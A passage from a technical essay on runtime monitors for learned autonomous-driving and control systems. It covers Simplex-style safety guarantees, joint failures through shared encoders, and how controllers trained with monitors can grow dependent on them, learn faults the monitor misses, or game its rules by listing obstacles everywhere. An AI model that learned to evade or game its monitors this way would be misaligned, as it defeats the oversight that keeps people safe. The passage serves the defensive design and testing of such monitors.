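where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.006 and b is 0.1 metres. At 80 metres, the monitor is then certain to detect anything at least 58 centimetres high, which includes an overturned truck. A box 40 centimetres high is certain to be detected only within 50 metres.

The guarantee also requires that the obstacle is wide enough (about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for one real scanner), that at least one beam lands on the road in front of it, and that the beams return. Smoke, fog and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can stop them from returning. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The guarantee does not cover deliberate falsification of the laser data. The proof covers how obstacles are separated from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out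 noise and draw boundaries around each obstacle.

At runtime, the monitor compares its obstacles with the network's object list. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car might hit it, the monitor brakes. Let D be the distance available for stopping, a the braking and L the longest delay. The car can always stop for a stationary obstacle if its speed stays below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

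For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds. That delay seems too short, because their measurements show a worst case of 38 milliseconds for obstacle detection and another 10 for the decision. With a delay of 48 milliseconds, the limit falls to about 17.4 m/s. If the brakes also took half a second to grip, as in the truck example, the limit would be about 14 m/s.

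The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none. This is a good result, but it depends on their own judgement of the disputed cases, and many of the obstacles are the same vehicles in successive frames.

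They also ran 2,400 simulations with Baidu's Apollo software and a vehicle in the car's path. When they removed the vehicle from the network's object list and the car started below the speed limit, it crashed no more often than a car that braked from the first moment. It crashed more often when it started above the limit, as the theory predicts.

Even this design lets the learned component influence the monitor's decision, because the monitor releases the brakes once the network lists an obstacle, whether or not the planner responds sensibly. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes while the network misses the deer and stops braking when the network detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. They defend this behavior because hitting the deer may be better than swerving or braking into other traffic, and the monitor cannot determine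 which is better. The guarantee therefore covers obstacles that the network fails to detect, but not detected obstacles that the planner ignores.

### Letting the planner try again

Perception Simplex can only brake, so a car that meets a broken-down vehicle stops behind it even if the next lane is empty. Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 design, adds communication in both directions. When the monitor rejects a planned action, it first returns the reason to the learned component:

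1. The learned component proposes an action, such as continuing at 20 m/s.
2. The monitor checks the action against its safety constraints and accepts it if it passes.
3. If it fails, the monitor sends back the constraints, for example the position of the undetected truck, and requests a new plan.
4. The monitor checks the new plan in the same way. If that also fails, the monitor brakes.

The gates for language-model agents described earlier work similarly when they reject a command and let the model propose another. The proof of safety is short because the final action can only be the original action, the new one or the monitor's own. The first two are used only after passing a check that never accepts an unsafe action, and the third is assumed to be safe. The proof holds even if the planner misinterprets or ignores the constraints, because the monitor checks whatever it returns.

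The proof leaves it to the engineers to make sure the constraints keep the car inside the recoverable set. A rule that only prohibited a collision in the next step would let the car pass the last point at which it could still stop.

Replanning also takes time. The proof assumes the state stays the same during all the checks, but if replanning takes 0.3 seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels 6 metres in that time. The monitor would then have to request a new plan at least 0.3 seconds before it would otherwise brake, and brake anyway if no acceptable plan arrived in time.

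### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Information flowing in the other direction is riskier, because a wrong output could make the monitor miss a danger. Bansal and colleagues draw the driving system as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Faults can travel along the arrows. They then sort the learned functions by their relation to the one that the monitor checks, which here is obstacle detection:

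- An upstream function feeds obstacle detection. An example is a program that crops and cleans the camera image.
- A downstream function depends on obstacle detection, as the planner does.
- An independent function has no path to or from obstacle detection. The paper's example is lane detection.

The monitor may use only independent functions. If it used the cropped image, a crop that removed the truck would cause both the network and the monitor to fail. A separate monitor should prevent this kind of common-cause fault. The paper also excludes downstream functions, because using them would create a loop that its analysis does not cover.

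Lane detection can reduce needless braking. The monitor still brakes for an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles further away.

A lane-detection fault makes the car's behaviour unsafe with probability f₁, and an obstacle-detection fault that nothing overrides does so with probability f₂. In Synergistic Simplex, a lane-detection fault also corrupts the monitor with probability f₃. The probability of unsafe behaviour depends on which functions have failed.

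| What has failed | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The first row contains the paper's main theorem. As long as lane detection works, the monitor still catches every missed obstacle that Perception Simplex would catch. The last row shows the drawback of Synergistic Simplex, which is a higher risk than with Perception Simplex when both functions fail. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, that risk is 0.92 without a monitor, 0.20 with Perception Simplex and 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex.

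Bansal and colleagues consider the increase marginal and acceptable, because a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. They compare assuming correct lanes to the usual assumption that the brakes work. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Perception Simplex needs working brakes to stop for an undetected truck, but its theorem about stationary obstacles does not require correct lanes. With the new design, a lane error can cause the car to drive into a truck that the old monitor would have braked for.

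Whether the increase is marginal depends on how often the two functions fail together. Like two checks that share a weakness, they may do so far more often than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

### Tests of the two links

The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator with TransFuser++, a learned driving network. They simulated a missed obstacle by recording the network's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination of system and obstacle position ten times.

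| Result | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, lane information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

With the obstacle in the lane, both monitors stopped the car and the run ended. With the obstacle beside the lane, lane information raised the share of completed routes from 0.1 to 0.7. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, even with so few runs. The collision figures are weaker evidence, because a system that crashed in one run in five would still have an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a crash. Even with lane information, the monitor slowed the car. Successful runs took about 15 seconds with either monitor and 10.5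 seconds without one.

TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from outside, so the researchers tested replanning separately, with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator, and no test combined the two links. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner often changed lanes before the monitor had to brake. This shows that replanning can keep a car moving, but how much the returned constraints contributed is unclear because the paper gives no completion rate for the same planner without them.

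The guarantees hold if obstacles are stationary, sensors work and, for the new design, lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues point out that they also hold for an obstacle moving away from the car, because it leaves more room to stop. This makes the design useful on motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Neither design would have guaranteed the safety of the woman in Tempe, because she was walking across the road, but a monitor that did not need to classify her might well have braked earlier.

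### Two outputs of one network

The tests never included a lane-detection fault. The researchers also replayed recorded actions, which bypassed whatever would make a real network miss an obstacle, so they could not tell whether the same cause would degrade the network's lane estimates.

Lane and obstacle detection in TransFuser++ are independent as Bansal and colleagues define the term, because neither output feeds the other. But both outputs come from the same earlier layers. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a large shared encoder that combines camera and laser data and extracts features from them. Smaller decoders turn these features into a map of the road with its lane markings, boxes around vehicles, and a driving path. Jaeger and colleagues first trained the encoder on all the perception tasks together, then trained the whole network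 at once.

In the graph, the encoder is therefore upstream of both outputs. If the monitor uses the lane estimate, a fault in the encoder can make the network miss the obstacle and also reach the monitor through the lane estimate. The paper prohibits a direct link from an upstream function to the monitor because it would allow this kind of joint failure. Passing the information through the lane decoder does not remove the path.

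The overturned truck could cause such a failure. It hides part of the lane markings, and the encoder's training data contained hardly any examples of a large white surface lying across the road. The network might omit the truck and also extend the lane boundary in the wrong place, so that the truck appears to be in the next lane. The monitor would detect the truck with its laser scanner but only release the accelerator.

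In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence that outputs of this kind can fail together. Their network had one shared encoder and separate decoders for distance, motion, object detection and segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. They made small changes to 100 test images to disturb one output at a time, then measured all four. The strongest attack on object detection lowered the detection score by 72 per cent and the segmentation score by 15 per cent. One attack on the distance estimate lowered both the segmentation and detection scores by about 40 per cent.

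The attacks lowered the motion detection score by only 1.5 to 5 per cent unless they were aimed at that task. Sobh and colleagues explain that motion detection also uses a second image, which they had not altered. Separate input data therefore seem to protect an output even within a shared network.

These results do not give a joint failure rate for lanes and obstacles. The segmentation score averages several categories, and a drop in that average does not show that both outputs failed on the same image. The images were also altered on purpose. Such changes can mislead separate networks too, so the shared encoder may not cause the whole effect.

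Shared layers do not make joint failures inevitable. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that an attacker finds it harder to mislead several outputs at once, so one may remain reliable when another fails. In a very different field, electron microscopy, *UniSTEM* (2026) compared two tasks of a shared model on 3,904 samples and found no evidence that they often failed on the same ones. But an attacker who wants to hide an obstacle from this monitor has reason to look for an image that disturbs both outputs, even if such images are rare.

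Engineers could measure the risk by collecting images in which the network misses an obstacle and checking how often its lane estimate is also wrong. They could also get the lane estimate from a separate source, such as a map or a conventional program that finds painted lines, and check that this source does not share the network's weaknesses.

The risk of using a learned output also depends on whether it gives the monitor a reason to brake or a reason not to. Lane information gives the monitor reasons not to brake, so an error can cause a crash. If the network instead reported a low obstacle that the laser scanner might miss, the monitor could add it to its own list while keeping every obstacle it had already found. An error would then cause needless braking, which has its own dangers, but it could not make the monitor ignore the truck.

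## Learned components that adapt to their monitor

The safety arguments so far treat the learned component as fixed, but companies retrain their networks regularly, and some researchers train them with the monitor already in place. A network that adapts to its monitor may learn to avoid interventions, come to depend on them, or drift towards dangers the monitor misses.

Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. A training program rewards the controller for good results, such as progress along a route, and adjusts it to increase the reward. A real car needs protection while learning this way, because some errors would cause crashes.

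### Shields and blocked actions

In shielded reinforcement learning, a shield blocks unsafe actions during and after training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield in advance from temporal-logic rules and a rough model of the surroundings. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank that must not overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because six more litres could flow in before it closes. Within such limits, the controller can learn to save energy.

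The shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. With replacement, the designers have to decide what the controller should learn from the blocked action. Suppose the planner wants to accelerate 43.3 metres from the truck, and a safety filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s² instead. The training program has three options:

- No penalty: it credits the proposed acceleration with the reward that followed the braking.
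- Penalty: it gives the proposed acceleration a negative reward.
- Corrected action: it records the braking as if the planner had chosen it.

Without a penalty, accelerating, holding speed and braking gently all earn the same reward, because the monitor changes each of them to braking at 3 m/s². The controller therefore has no reason to prefer the mildest error. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A penalty proportional to the correction makes the rewards differ, since accelerating at 3 m/s² needs a correction of 6 m/s² and braking at 2 m/s² needs only 1 m/s². In earlier work that Markgraf and colleagues review, controllers trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with fixed penalties or none.

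Training on the corrected action gives the controller an example of safe behaviour but doesn't show it how bad its own proposal was. This method worked very badly when Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained controllers to balance an upright pendulum. They used two learning algorithms and tested each controller from 1,000 starting positions. Controllers trained on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Controllers trained with a penalty completed all 500 steps of every run without proposing one.

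### Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues built the penalty into a version of Simplex that retrains the learned controller during operation:

1. The monitor hands control to the fallback when the learned controller proposes an action that would leave the recoverable set within one time step.
2. While the fallback drives, the learned controller keeps proposing actions that have no effect. A simulation predicts where each would have led.
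3. The training program gives unrecoverable proposals a large negative reward and scores the others by performance. It adds them to the data from the original training and updates the network at every step.
4. Control returns with some hysteresis, for example when a simulation of the retrained controller shows no new intervention in the near future.

The fallback's own actions never serve as training examples, because the network might then learn to imitate its cautious driving.

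In one case study, a simulated rover had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the old and new networks from the same 1,000 starting positions, without the fallback. The number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining after interventions concentrates on situations that the rover encounters. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result is only weak evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings.

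The other case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained its controller. The fallback switches the pump off, since nothing can remove insulin already given. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Retraining does not weaken the Simplex guarantee, because the monitor still checks every action. But the network learns to satisfy the monitor's model of danger. If that model assumes a dry road, the network receives no penalty for driving too fast on a wet one.

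### Controllers that depend on the monitor

A controller that has always had a monitor may behave badly without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out when this happens. They compared two learning algorithms, four kinds of monitor and several learning signals. For each combination, they trained ten controllers from different random starting points. They tested every controller with its monitor on and off.

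In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that decreased as it approached. The table shows results for PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a Simplex monitor that used a precomputed safe region.

| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Unsafe steps per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, penalty for real violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
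| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Monitor, corrected actions | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The second row shows that a controller's success rate may not reveal its dependence on the monitor. Without the monitor, these controllers docked almost as often, but they broke a speed limit in two thirds of their steps.

Docking controllers also became dependent on the monitor when it simulated the fallback instead. When the researchers switched the monitor off, the success rate fell from 92 to 34 per cent for controllers trained without a penalty and from 73 to 46 per cent for those trained with one. In a three-dimensional version of the task, controllers trained with a penalty did as well without the monitor as with it. A penalty therefore makes dependence less likely but does not rule it out. Controllers from the same set-up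 also differed depending on their random starting points. Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising real violations in simulation without a monitor, or penalising interventions if the training itself has to be safe.

Newer experiments show the same effect. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. With a safety filter in both training and operation, the robot succeeded in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 tests. When the filter was removed after training, the same controller succeeded in 38.7 per cent, compared with 51.4 per cent for a controller trained and tested without one. When training combined the filter with a penalty for unsafe proposals, the controller succeeded in 92.7 per cent of tests without the filter.

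Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report an even larger effect for teams of robots. Controllers trained behind a filter with SAC, another common algorithm, collided in 98 per cent of runs without the filter. The researchers give two reasons. The filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals, so the training program overvalues them. It also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape them.

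Their remedy is to learn only from the actions the robots carried out, and to add artificial near-collisions in which the filter supplies the right response. This suggests that learning from corrected actions can work if the examples cover the dangerous states. In 1,800 runs without a filter, robots that sensed only their nearby surroundings had no collisions, which puts the collision rate below about 1 in 600 with 95 per cent confidence. Teams of three robots with a view of the whole scene still collided in 7 to 8 per cent of runs among four obstacles.

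Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors do not accumulate for robots whose speed the controller sets directly. Suppose the filter keeps a margin of 10 centimetres and limits a robot's approach speed, in m/s, to twice its remaining distance to that margin, in metres. The robot cannot collide if it never exceeds this speed limit by more than 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s. There is no guarantee that the controller will stay within that tolerance in states that its training did not cover.

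### Keeping the monitor on

Dependence on the monitor might seem harmless in runtime assurance, because the monitor normally stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training and operating with the same perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe way of driving remains available, including the best one. The learning algorithm needs no safety penalty to find it.

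*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to competitive games between robots. In the main test, two four-legged robots each try to reach the opponent's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter, then trained the playing strategy with the filter on and left it on during matches. In simulation, these robots won more often than those trained with eight other safe-learning methods. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter continues to learn alongside the controller. Its training data retain earlier unsafe and borderline examples so that the filter does not forget them as the controller's behaviour changes.

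Removing the monitor can also hurt performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the override and its penalty from a controller that decides how often to update its commands. For a pole balanced on a cart, the average interval between updates fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, so the controller had to communicate more often. The experiment does not show whether the override or the penalty made the difference.

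The proof by Oh and colleagues requires a filter that allows all recoverable actions and no unrecoverable ones. Real filters make mistakes, and a dependent controller gives them more opportunities to do so. The designers intended two layers of protection, but the dependent controller leaves little more than one. Testing the controller in simulation with the monitor off therefore makes sense, even if the monitor will always be on in service.

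### Selecting the monitor's mistakes

A monitor with a low error rate can still fail often if it has to judge many proposals. Suppose it wrongly approves 1 per cent of unsafe actions, and a planner submits 100 unsafe proposals. If the errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Even a planner that is not hostile will then carry out the approved action if it tries again after each rejection. One that ranks the approved proposals by travel time may also choose that action, since driving too fast saves time.

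*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that the probability of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. It stays at 1 per cent if the monitor errs on either all 100 proposals or none, and reaches 100 per cent if no two errors ever occur together. Allowing a single replanning attempt, as Synergistic Simplex does, at most doubles the monitor's error rate.

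Training can also favour faults that the monitor misses, but more slowly. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 dangerous faults, of which the monitor catches 990. Penalties for interventions teach the controller to avoid those 990 but not the other ten. The monitor now misses every remaining fault, so its miss rate has risen from 1 to 100 per cent, although the danger has not increased. If the missed faults also save time, the controller earns more reward for them and makes them more often. A crash during training would discourage these faults, but a near miss might not.

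Fewer interventions may therefore mean either that the controller has become safer or that it has learned to make mistakes the monitor does not detect. Engineers can distinguish the two with a separate check that was not used in training.

The controller can also exploit a weakness in the monitor's rules. Perception Simplex, for instance, releases the brakes once the network lists the obstacle it braked for. Training that rewarded the network for avoiding interventions could teach it to list obstacles everywhere, which would keep the monitor from intervening without making the planner stop for any of them.

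### Guarantees for any source of proposals

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* examines when a safety guarantee holds for every possible generator, its term for whatever proposes the actions. In its solution, the monitor certifies a complete set of permitted actions before each decision instead of testing proposals one at a time. The monitor errs if the set contains any unrecoverable action. If the probability of such an error is 1 per cent, a generator that submits a million proposals still has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting an unrecoverable one approved in that decision. Bounding this probability is also necessary for the guarantee, because a generator with access to the true state could pick an unrecoverable action whenever the set contained one.

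In the car, the set might be every acceleration up to a limit that the monitor calculates from speed and distance. If both measurements are right, every acceleration within the limit is safe, however many the learned component proposes. If the measured distance is too large, a single proposal may cause a crash, but further proposals don't increase the monitor's error.

Over a whole trip, the probability of breaking a safety limit is at most

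Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the monitor's range of possible states. Σε is the sum over all decisions of the probability that the monitor's calculation permits an action that is unrecoverable from at least one state in that range. η is the residual design risk mentioned earlier. A fixed calculation that provably permits only recoverable actions makes every ε zero, which leaves a bound of Γ + η. The bound still holds if someone replaces the generator mid-trip, even with a hostile one.

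The theorem assumes that the generator has no other way to reach the brakes and steering. The generator's claims may shrink the permitted set but must not enlarge it without a separate check, so a monitor that relaxes its limits when the network reports high confidence loses the guarantee. Γ must also hold for every generator, which is difficult for monitors calibrated on one controller's trips. For example, if a retrained planner follows lorries more closely, they block more of the laser scanner's view, and the old error rate may be too low.

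As with the set-valued monitor, the cost is lost availability. A second theorem shows that this cost is unavoidable. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the monitor's data are similar in both. Let α be the probability of certifying an unsafe set in the dangerous state, β the probability of refusing the action in the harmless state, and δ the total variation distance between the data from the two states. Then

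α + β + δ ≥ 1.

For example, holding speed may be safe if the laser has detected spray and unsafe if it has detected a truck. If δ is 0.1 and the designers want α to be at most 0.01, β is at least 0.89. The car must then refuse to hold its speed in at least 89 per cent of cases with only spray. A better sensor can lower this minimum by increasing δ, but a better planner cannot. The car could also choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down early.

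### Freezing, re-testing or relying on a bound

The simplest option after approval is to freeze the learned component, so that its measured fault rate and the monitor's miss rate continue to describe the same system. But freezing also preserves known defects, such as driving into closed freeway lanes, and prevents the component from adapting as roads change. It doesn't undo any dependence on the monitor that the component acquired in training, and a frozen planner that submits many proposals can still end up with one that the monitor wrongly accepts.

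Re-testing the monitor after every update allows the network to improve but takes a long time. As with Auto GCAS, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 faults without a miss. These must be faults of the new network, because training may have removed the ones the monitor used to catch. At ten dangerous faults per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 30,000 hours of driving, and a safer network needs longer. Simulation is faster but includes only the faults it can reproduce. A full test after each update is impossible for a system like Neural Simplex, which changes its network at every step while the fallback drives.

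A bound that does not depend on the component avoids most of this work, and the original Simplex proof is already a bound of this kind. It is the best option where a monitor can calculate safe actions from trustworthy physical measurements. Many monitors do not meet that condition, so the work after an update depends on what the monitor uses:

| Monitor | Effect of retraining the network | Work after the update |
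|---|---|---|
| Laser distance and braking formula | Interventions may become more or less frequent | Check availability, and that the sensing assumptions still hold |
| Autoencoder for camera images | The network may now be wrong about different images | Measure the miss rate on the new network's errors |
| Distance between activations | The stored activations no longer match the network | Rebuild and recalibrate the monitor |
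| Laser check that uses the network's lane estimate | Lane errors may coincide with missed obstacles more often | Test both outputs for joint failures |

For the last three monitors, a practical compromise is to group improvements into occasional releases, test each release together with its monitor, and freeze both until the next release. Continuous learning in service is much easier to justify with the first monitor.
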